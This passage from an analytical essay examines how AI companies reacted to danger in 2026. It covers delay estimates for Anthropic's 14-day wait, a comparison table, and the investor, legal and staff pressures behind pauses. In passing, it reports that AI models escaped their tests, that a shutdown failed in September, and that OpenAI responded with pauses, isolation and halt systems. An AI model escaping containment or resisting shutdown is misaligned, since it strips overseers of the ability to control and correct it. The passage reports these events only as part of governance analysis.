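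The 14-day wait should do more if Anthropic keeps to it, because it applies to every new frontier model and not just once. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Any error in the model would affect both results, so they do not independently confirm each other.

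| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all office work |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | Superintelligence |

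Amodei wants legislators to require a wait of at least 60 days. Gould and Bostock point out that this would fall well short of the extra year or two he had hoped pacing could bring. Research slows only slightly during a wait, because scientists can use the previous model, which is nearly as good.

The reply to Lifland's estimate is that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, rather than to postpone capabilities. Amodei gave this purpose in a passage that StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces. Thieves who copied the weights would have the model itself, so six weeks of work on security could matter even if research barely slowed. On this view, people should judge the delay in January by what Anthropic had fixed by then. Amodei said he might extend it if progress was not good enough,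 but outsiders could check that decision only if the company published the standard it was using.

Amodei also called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a late product may lose customers for six weeks while the company's research falls only days behind. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a less generous possibility, that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the first commenter was right.

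Some critics think the dispute over days overlooks the main issue. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving fast through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop rather than slow down a little. Lifland also wants AI research to pause, so that the United States can negotiate a slowdown with China. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether careful work over the next year or two can make superintelligence safe, and estimates of delay cannot resolve that.

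### The four questions applied to the companies

How many options leaders considered is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because companies publish their decisions but seldom the alternatives they rejected. The table instead shows how many different measures the companies adopted, which is a poor but usable substitute.

| Episode | Measures adopted | Who decided | How new | How easy to revise |
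|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code red and merger | A chatbot, faster reviews, one AI laboratory | Chief executive, with the founders | Existing technology, new willingness to release it | Products easy; merger hard |
| OpenAI's code red | One priority and several postponements | Chief executive | More work on the main product | Easy; lasted weeks |
| Anthropic's silent limits on Fable 5 | One hidden rule, then a visible one | The company alone | An unusual degree of secrecy | Very easy; reversed in two days |
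| OpenAI's pauses and new controls | Pauses, isolation, halt system, reviews, outside assessors | Company leaders, with outsiders now checking | Borrowed methods, some new to AI training | Easy, because OpenAI wrote the rules |
| Anthropic's autumn measures | Delay, release hold, 14-day wait, staff transfers | Company leaders, with outsiders now checking | The wait was new; holding models back was not | Easy; the wait is an experiment |

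The companies adopted more kinds of measures when their own models alarmed them than when a rival did. The theories suggest the opposite. This may be partly because the responses to unruly models developed over several months, and OpenAI's first response to each escape was the simplest available, which was to stop. The companies may also have lacked strong habits to fall back on, because nobody had much experience with models that broke out of their tests.

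Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A few leaders make the final decision, but they must hear from specialists first, which is not required when they declare a code red over a rival's product.

The companies can easily revise all of the safety measures. This is useful for the 14-day wait, which Anthropic can lengthen once it knows its drawbacks, but it weakens a promise to stop, as Anthropic's policy change in February showed.

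### Money and routines

Gilbert found that threatened newspapers spent more on the internet while their working routines became more rigid. The AI companies also moved resources. Google reassigned whole teams in 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic shifted staff and other resources to safety in 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their routines at about the same time. OpenAI cut its training runs off from the internet and introduced reviews between stages, and Anthropic changed when its researchers may use a new model. These cases therefore show Gilbert's pattern at most weakly.

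One reason may be that the danger came from the routines themselves. A newspaper could invest in a website without changing how it printed the paper, but OpenAI could not make its training safer without changing how it trained. König and colleagues would also point to a moderate sense of control. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and OpenAI's leaders spoke of safeguards they could build, so neither company acted out of helplessness.

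These measures call for caution, partly because companies describe new procedures when they want to reassure the public, and a rule on a web page may work badly in practice, as the failed shutdown in September showed. Both companies also still follow the same central routine of training a more capable model, testing it, releasing it and using it to help build the next. Of all the measures, Anthropic's wait interferes most directly with that cycle, but for only 14 days at a time.

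Outside groups such as METR, which now work inside both companies, could provide better evidence by reporting whether staff follow the new rules when a deadline is close.

### Investors, law and staff

Some pressures other than danger could have led these companies to take the same measures. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and that the stock had dipped below its offer price of $83 the week before Amodei's essay. Nolan reports that it rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise cannot have caused the delay, which had already begun, but it suggests that investors did not see the measures as a serious sacrifice. They may have thought that a careful company would attract less regulation, or taken the essay as a sign of how capable Anthropic's next models would be.

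Law explains some of the companies' paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* links the company's practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither the act nor the code explains why OpenAI stopped training for 11 days in September. The White House was not asking for a pause either, and Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Congress may have mattered more, since the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face breach and Democrats had promised to regulate AI if they won the House, which they did in November.

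Competition law may have discouraged a joint pause. Altman suggested in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, and he backed Amodei's call to slow down. TechSpot reports that their agreement helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Companies that agree to delay products can look like a cartel even if their reason is safety, so separate pauses are legally simpler than a shared one.

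Pressure from staff is the best documented. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They pointed out that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Researchers resigned and published warnings during the summer, and a former Anthropic employee spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some of them thought training should stop.

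Threat-rigidity theory predicts this kind of dissent when people blame their own organization for a danger, but the dissent weakened leaders less than the theory suggests. By August the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and backed the employees' statement, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Leaders and staff then disagreed more about how much to slow down than about whether to slow down.

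The effects of staff pressure and danger are hard to separate, because the employees who objected were often those who had seen the models misbehave. The order of events helps a little. OpenAI's September pause began with the escape on 20 September, although Altman had by then been discussing a slowdown for at least nine days. Staff concern had probably made a pause easier to choose, but the escape determined when it happened. No such event triggered Anthropic's delay, so persuasion by employees and Amodei's own argument in September could have counted for more there.
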